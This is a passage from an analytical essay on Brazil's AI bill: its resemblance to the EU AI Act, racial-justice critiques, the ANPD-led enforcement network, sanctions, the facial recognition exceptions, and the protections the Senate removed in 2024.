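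She would still have had some protection. The LGPD already lets people request a review of decisions that a machine makes alone. A labour regulator could also have added duties under the 2020 bill, but she would have had to wait for it to act.

### Is the design European?

The Brazilian proposal clearly resembles the European Union's AI Act. Both prohibit some uses of AI and list others as high-risk, including recruitment. The European Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021, almost a year before the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists began work. The jurists heard from a European Commission official and several European professors.

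Kalil (2026), in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* ("Anthropology of Algorithmic Regulation"), argues that the bill is more than a local adaptation of foreign law, because Brazil was drafting it while the European act was still going through the legislature. The timing only partly supports her argument, since the jurists already had the European proposal. Canziani had used it too, telling the Chamber that her own text took its "risk-based management" from the European Union, although she left out the bans and the list of high-risk uses.

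Bioni and colleagues see the bill as part of a wider movement, with similar methods in a Canadian bill, a Chilean bill and guidelines from the OECD and UNESCO. They also identify features that respond to Brazilian conditions. The 2023 text took its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil, and provided for vulnerable groups to help assess the risks that affect them. Bioni and colleagues wanted to build on Brazil's environmental law, which gives civil society a place in public hearings and on official councils.

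They found that the 2023 text did not expressly include diffuse and collective rights, such as the rights to work and to a healthy environment, among the matters that an impact assessment must cover. The bill owed much to Zanatta's colleagues, but it left out part of what he considers most important about data protection.

The Brazilian bill also has a more demanding impact assessment rule than Europe's AI Act. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from some users of high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants is exempt, although its supplier has other duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation. The Brazilian bill requires an assessment for every high-risk use, and the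 duty applies to developers as well as users.

The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Zanatta and Rielli wrote their analysis almost a year before that proposal. The delay lends some support to Canziani's worry about compliance costs, and it is a warning for Brazil, whose regulator has far less money to prepare guidance. Kalil makes the related point that poorer countries can adopt richer countries' regulatory models more easily than they can acquire the institutional capacity to apply them.

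### Racism, colonial history and the limits of risk classes

In their 2024 article, Zanatta, Hana Figueira and Marina Garrote ask what Brazilian social theory can contribute to AI law. They criticize the 2020 bill, especially Canziani's version, which they say treats innovation and legal certainty as the main goals in a country shaped by slavery and the killing of Indigenous people.

Figueira and colleagues take the idea of "racism by denial" from Lélia Gonzalez, a pioneer of black feminism in Brazil. She argued that belief in harmonious racial mixing lets Brazilians deny that racism exists, which keeps it out of public debate. Figueira and colleagues see the same denial in the bill's "search for neutrality". The bill calls for developers to reduce bias, but it does not directly prohibit discriminatory systems or address the police violence that AI could make worse.

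Silvio Almeida, a jurist and philosopher who was human rights minister when the article appeared, told the Senate's jurists in May 2022 that no technology is neutral. His example was an AI system that selects students for public universities. If its designers measure merit by what white private schools teach, black applicants from state schools will do worse even though the software treats everyone's answers alike. This is the article's best illustration because the discrimination comes from the choice of what to measure, so correcting a faulty calculation would not remove it.

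The article takes a more radical criticism from Ailton Krenak, an Indigenous leader who helped to win the chapter on Indigenous rights in the 1988 constitution. Krenak rejects the idea of progress used to justify mining and polluting rivers, which his people regard as grandfathers. Under the 2020 bill, AI should benefit "humanity", and the article questions whose idea of humanity this is, since nobody had consulted Indigenous peoples.

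The later bill meets many of the article's legal demands. It gives everyone a right against unlawful discrimination, defines indirect discrimination and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. Almeida's university software would be high-risk, and an honest assessment would have to examine what the software measures.

Figueira and colleagues criticised the 2020 bill for failing to ban predictive systems in criminal justice and facial recognition in public security. The AI bill only partly addresses this criticism. It prohibits predicting crime from personality or past behaviour, but it classes police analysis of large datasets to find "behavioral profiles" as high-risk, which makes it lawful under conditions. The two could be hard to tell apart in practice.

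The bill does less for participation. The article argued that poor and marginalised communities should have a significant part in how institutions introduce AI. Zanatta and Rielli describe a role for companies in setting the criteria for the impact assessment in the 2024 text, but mention none for affected communities, and the Senate had by then removed the role planned for workers. The commission that drafted the original text had no black or Indigenous members, as the Coalizão Direitos na Rede pointed out, although it invited a more diverse group to its hearings.

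No system of risk classes can address Krenak's criticism. An impact assessment is a way to work out how to make a particular system acceptable, and it can lead at most to the conclusion that nobody should use it. It does not cover whether economic development is the right goal, and the AI bill still promotes innovation and competitiveness. Figueira and colleagues do not fully explain how a statute could do otherwise. The theorists they draw on give strong reasons for a law that seriously addresses racism, but the case for impact assessments as the remedy depends on the more ordinary argument that it is better to look for discrimination before a system is in use.

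## Enforcement, facial recognition and the compromises in the Senate

### From one authority to a network of regulators

Under the AI bill, companies would write their own impact assessments, so it matters a great deal who checks them. In 2024 the Senate gave that job to the SIA, a network of existing regulators that the ANPD would coordinate. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the CTIA abandoned the idea of a centralised authority in June and July of that year. Businesses in several industries had wanted a sectoral approach, so that no new state agency would hold too much power.

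The change was more gradual than this account suggests. Laura Schertel Mendes, the law professor who was rapporteur for the Senate's commission of jurists, told the CTIA in October 2023 that the original bill already proposed a "hybrid" system, with one coordinating authority working alongside the sectoral regulators (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas* ["Stenographic Notes"], 2023). The dispute in 2024 was therefore mostly about how much power the coordinating authority should have.

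There are good reasons to share enforcement among several regulators. A bank's fraud detector and a hospital's diagnostic software raise different technical problems, and the Central Bank and the health regulator already know the companies involved. A new agency would also take time to build, as the ANPD's slow start showed. *AI Policy Debates in Brazil* (Grohmann, Paraná and colleagues, 2025) reports that forty business associations published an open letter in April 2024 asking for collaboration between regulators. However, several regulators may interpret the same law differently.

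The ANPD accepted the hybrid model but wanted the coordinating authority to have much more power. In its May proposals, *PL 2338* (2024), it asked Congress to give that authority the sole power to impose the law's sanctions and the final say, within the administration, on what the law means. The authority would have to consult sectoral regulators before making rules for their sectors, but its powers over AI would prevail over theirs. The ANPD argued that this would give companies more certainty and prevent citizens' rights from varying between sectors. It also had an interest in the outcome, since it presented itself as the best body to lead the system.

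The ANPD got the leading role but not the sole power to punish. Zanatta and Rielli describe four parts of the SIA in the text that the CTIA approved:

- The ANPD coordinates the system, represents Brazil in international AI bodies, sets procedures for impact assessments and regulates economic activities that have no regulator of their own.
- Sectoral regulators, such as those for telecommunications, health products, aviation and electricity, make rules and apply sanctions in their own fields.
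- The Permanent Regulatory Cooperation Council for Artificial Intelligence (CRIA) produces guidelines and gives the regulators a permanent forum, which can also make cooperation agreements with civil society.
- The Committee of Artificial Intelligence Experts and Scientists (CECIA) offers guidance on the technical and scientific development of AI.

A retail chain that uses AI to screen job applicants would come under the ANPD, because Brazil has no retail regulator. A bank using the same software would be a harder case, because the Central Bank supervises banks but hiring is not a financial service. The ANPD warned about this problem in May 2024 when it objected to a draft that gave the coordinator "full" powers only where no sectoral regulator existed.

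Zanatta and Rielli contrast the SIA with the European Union's AI Office, which they present as a centralising model. The contrast is too sharp, because Europe also has a hybrid system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

### Sanctions

Senator Gomes's April 2024 draft provided for fines, publication of the violation, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years, a ban on using certain databases, and suspension of the AI system. Anyone who developed, supplied or used a prohibited system would receive at least a fine, and a company would also have to suspend some or all of its activities. The ANPD wanted to add daily fines and to send the money to the Diffuse Rights Fund, as the LGPD already does.

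The Senate's final text caps fines at 50 million reais per violation and, for companies, at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. The largest technology companies could easily afford 50 million reais, so suspension is the more serious threat to them. But a regulator that suspends a widely used system must expect a court challenge and will need technical evidence to defend its decision.

### The ANPD's capacity in 2026

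The ANPD has far more staff than when the Senate voted. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* ("ANPD Will Have an AI Centre and Strengthens Its Structure to Oversee New Technologies"), reports about 500 employees in September 2026, compared with 157 in 2025. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of staff, but the department for technological innovation alone grew from 17 people in April to 43. The ANPD is also setting up an AI centre to train specialists and build the infrastructure for analysing AI systems.

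The agency is also gaining practical experience through its first AI sandbox, which has been testing ways to make automated decisions transparent and explainable with companies in medical diagnosis, transport and financial-sector security. It has opened proceedings on the use of personal data to train generative AI, and it monitors tools that produce sexualised images of people without their consent. Jorge Fontelles, from its inspection staff, said that companies' reports under the LGPD must reflect what they actually do with data and not just satisfy a formality. The same standard would suit the AI bill's impact assessments, but applying it takes time because someone must compare each report with the system it describes.

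The next sandbox and much of the new capacity will go to the 2025 law on children's online safety. The agency still buys outside expertise on its core subjects. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos* ("ANPD Pays R$82,800 for Consultancy for Studies"), identified five consultancies costing R$82,800 each, on subjects that included AI and digital advertising. At the time, in November 2026, the agency had only an interim president.

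The ANPD's limited powers are a bigger problem than its staffing. Until Congress passes both the AI bill and the president's separate bill on the SIA, the agency can act on AI mainly where personal data or children's safety is involved. It can investigate recruitment software, because that software processes applicants' data, but it has no comparable authority over software that controls a water network, even though the AI bill may class such software as high-risk.

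The ANPD could therefore plausibly coordinate the other regulators and investigate a few important cases a year, but its budget is probably too small for it to check impact assessments routinely. Riskification would then depend heavily on associations and prosecutors to find the bad assessments.

### A ban on facial recognition with four exceptions

Police use of AI is particularly hard to regulate. The ANPD asked Congress to guarantee the coordinating authority's independence from the government because the authority would have to regulate the public sector. The LGPD does not apply to data processing done solely for public security, so the AI bill would set limits on police forces that the data protection law does not.

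Mendes told the senators that 90% of the people arrested through facial monitoring in Brazil were black, citing a 2019 survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes. The survey counted 151 arrests, and black people made up 90.5% of those whose race was recorded. The figure is now mainly of historical value, as the use of cameras has grown since. Data Privacy Brasil's profile page *Pedro Saliba* describes a broader surveillance system that combines facial recognition in public spaces, citizens' reporting apps and images shared by private companies.

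The 2019 count also does not show how many arrests were mistakes. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, described one source of error. In the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) for 26 October, she says that many systems learned mostly from pictures of white Western men and therefore confuse black people with one another. But the arrests could also reflect where the police put cameras, or whose names are in the database of arrest warrants. Better software would correct only the mistaken matches. Cases in which a witness picks the wrong face from police photographs should not be added to the evidence on cameras, because a person makes that match.

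The campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") wants a full ban on facial recognition in public security. The bill instead prohibits remote biometric identification in real time in public spaces, with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations or proceedings, if a judge has given prior authorisation, there is reasonable evidence that the person took part in a crime, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor;
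- searches for crime victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- crimes in progress that carry a prison sentence of more than two years, provided that the police notify a judge immediately;
- the recapture of escaped defendants, and the enforcement of arrest warrants and restrictive measures that a judge has ordered.

The first exception is narrow, but the fourth is very broad. Finding people with outstanding warrants requires comparing every passer-by's face with a list, so police could legally run cameras continuously in a busy street. The prohibition would then still allow much of what its supporters probably expect it to stop. It also covers only real-time identification, not later searches of recorded video.

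Those who defend the exceptions can reply that a judge has already approved each arrest and that the cameras only help to carry it out. They can also point to missing children and armed attackers, whom most people would want the police to find quickly. The bill also requires any use to be proportionate, strictly necessary to serve the public interest and subject to judicial oversight, and a public authority must review the algorithm's inferences.

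The ANPD had some influence on the Senate's text. It wanted public authorities to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometric systems, and the text includes this duty. It also asked the senators to drop a ban on processing data about race in such systems, arguing that the law should forbid unlawful discrimination rather than the processing itself. The argument is sensible, since nobody can check whether cameras misidentify black people more often without knowing the race of the people they misidentify.

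Zanatta and Rielli note that Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024. Its allies in the Coalizão Direitos na Rede also wanted stricter rules. According to Grohmann and colleagues, the coalition coordinated a letter in July 2024 in which 55 organisations and political groups supported much of the bill but asked for changes on facial recognition and credit scoring. The exceptions for facial recognition nevertheless stayed in the bill.

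The compromise could be better than no law, since police forces already use facial recognition and even weak conditions might restrain them. But a federal law that lists permitted uses would give the police a clear legal basis, and lawyers challenging a camera system could no longer argue that Congress had never approved one. Zanatta's theory supports the campaign, since scanning faces in a street is a diffuse harm even if each arrest is lawful.

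### What the Senate took out

The removals began well before the final vote. The April 2024 draft listed credit scoring and large-scale content recommendation among possible high-risk uses, but Zanatta and Rielli's list for December includes neither. The table combines their account with Martins's (2025) in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*.

| What the senators removed | When | Who asked for it |
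|---|---|---|
| Protections against mass layoffs | 28 November 2024 | National Confederation of Industry (CNI) |
| Workers' right to take part in impact assessments | 28 November 2024 | CNI |
| Risks to information integrity, free expression and democracy as criteria for naming new high-risk uses | By 5 December 2024 | Technology companies and opposition members of Congress |
| Duty of generative AI developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial release | By 5 December 2024 | Not known |
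| Social media recommendation systems as a high-risk use | Between April and December 2024 | Technology industry |
| Credit scoring as a high-risk use | Between April and December 2024 | Not known |

"Information integrity" means, roughly, that people can get reliable and varied information. Gomes justified removing this criterion as necessary to protect freedom of expression. Opposition members feared that a regulator could use such a broad criterion to censor content. The senators also added an article that leaves it to a separate law to regulate how online content circulates, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend it. Martins rejects the charge of censorship because the bill did not regulate speech. But the worry had some basis, since a power to classify recommendation systems as high-risk could have affected which posts people see.

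Removing the duty on generative AI developers is harder to justify on these grounds. Besides risks to information, the duty covered risks to fundamental rights and the environment, and the senators could have kept those parts.

Martins also describes how technology companies changed their tactics. They had campaigned openly against an earlier bill on online platforms, and Google had criticised it on its Brazilian home page. This time they left the public arguments to sympathetic senators and experts from organisations they funded. In March 2024 a group that included senators visited Washington and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the senators later submitted dozens of amendments, some with identical wording. The identical wording suggests coordination but does not prove that the companies wrote the amendments.

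For workers, the CNI's success mattered most. The confederation had argued in July 2024 that the bill placed a "heavy regulatory apparatus" on research and development as well as on the use of AI. CUT, Brazil's largest trade union federation, had endorsed the bill in late 2023 and wanted employers to negotiate the use of AI with workers' representatives. In *IA e Direitos para quem trabalha* (2024) ("AI and Rights for Those Who Work"), Zanatta, Eduardo Mendonça, Júlia Mendonça and Carla Rodrigues had argued that AI could affect labour relations at many levels.

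The final text keeps only a softer provision, which directs the regulators and the labour ministry to develop guidelines on reducing the risk of job losses, improving health and safety, valuing collective agreements and training workers. A warehouse worker could still contest a decision by software that rates her performance, because such software is high-risk. But she and her colleagues would have no right to help assess it before their employer started using it. This is a serious loss by Zanatta's standards, since his definition of riskification includes collective negotiation.

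### Why Zanatta and Rielli still supported the bill

In November, Data Privacy Brasil publicly expressed concern about attempts to weaken the bill. But in December, Zanatta and Rielli wrote that the organisation viewed the agreement in the CTIA "very positively", and they urged both houses to pass the text without further setbacks.

They supported it mainly because it kept its structure, including the risk classes and impact assessments, and because the senators had not changed the chapter on rights in the final stage. Artists and journalists had also gained new protection. AI developers would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they used, pay for them and respect an author's refusal, with exceptions for non-commercial research.

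They also feared that the alternative was a weaker bill. Senator Marcos Rogério had proposed removing the copyright rules and the remaining provisions on workers, which he said would create "excessive bureaucracy". Gomes rejected both amendments. Zanatta and Rielli warned that others might still try to remove the regulators' power to intervene. Reopening the text could therefore have lost them more than it gained, especially as Gomes could cite support from the banks' federation, the São Paulo industry federation and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

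Some of those who wanted less regulation were dissatisfied. The think tank ITS Rio, in an analysis Martins cites, counted 56 obligations in the November version and found that more than half applied equally to developers, distributors and the companies that use AI. Under the European act, most obligations fall on developers alone. Brazil's federal audit court had also warned that excessive or premature rules could harm innovation, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) ("Agenda of the 17th Meeting"). The Senate did address some of the criticism. Mattiuzzo had complained in 2023 that the bill gave people the same rights regardless of a system's risk, and the final text reserves some rights for people affected by high-risk systems. The final text also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which meets part of the CNI's objection.

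Martins calls the Senate's version "watered-down", and Grohmann and colleagues argue that the bill neglects workers, including the people who label data to train AI. Grohmann and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the bill offers no guidance on AI in the workplace, since the April draft listed recruitment, task allocation and performance monitoring as possible high-risk uses. But their analysis ends in September 2024, and the cuts in November strengthened their main complaint.

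The evidence of Zanatta's part in the Senate's debate comes mainly from his own writing. He and Rielli write that "we argued" for specific rules in public hearings, but do not say who spoke. Bruno Bioni appeared for Data Privacy Brasil at the hearing on 17 October 2023. Zanatta was not among the listed speakers on 26 October 2023, or among the eight people invited to discuss risk classification on 1 July 2024, most of whom came from business associations or companies.

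While the deputies were considering the bill in 2025, Data Privacy Brasil published an article titled "Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil". According to its summary, which names no author, legislation cannot be the country's only response to the spread of AI. By then the organisation was defending the Senate's compromise in the Chamber, which had not been party to it. Supporters of stricter rules had already given up their demands about workers and information integrity to get the bill through the Senate, so they had little left to concede if the deputies asked for more.
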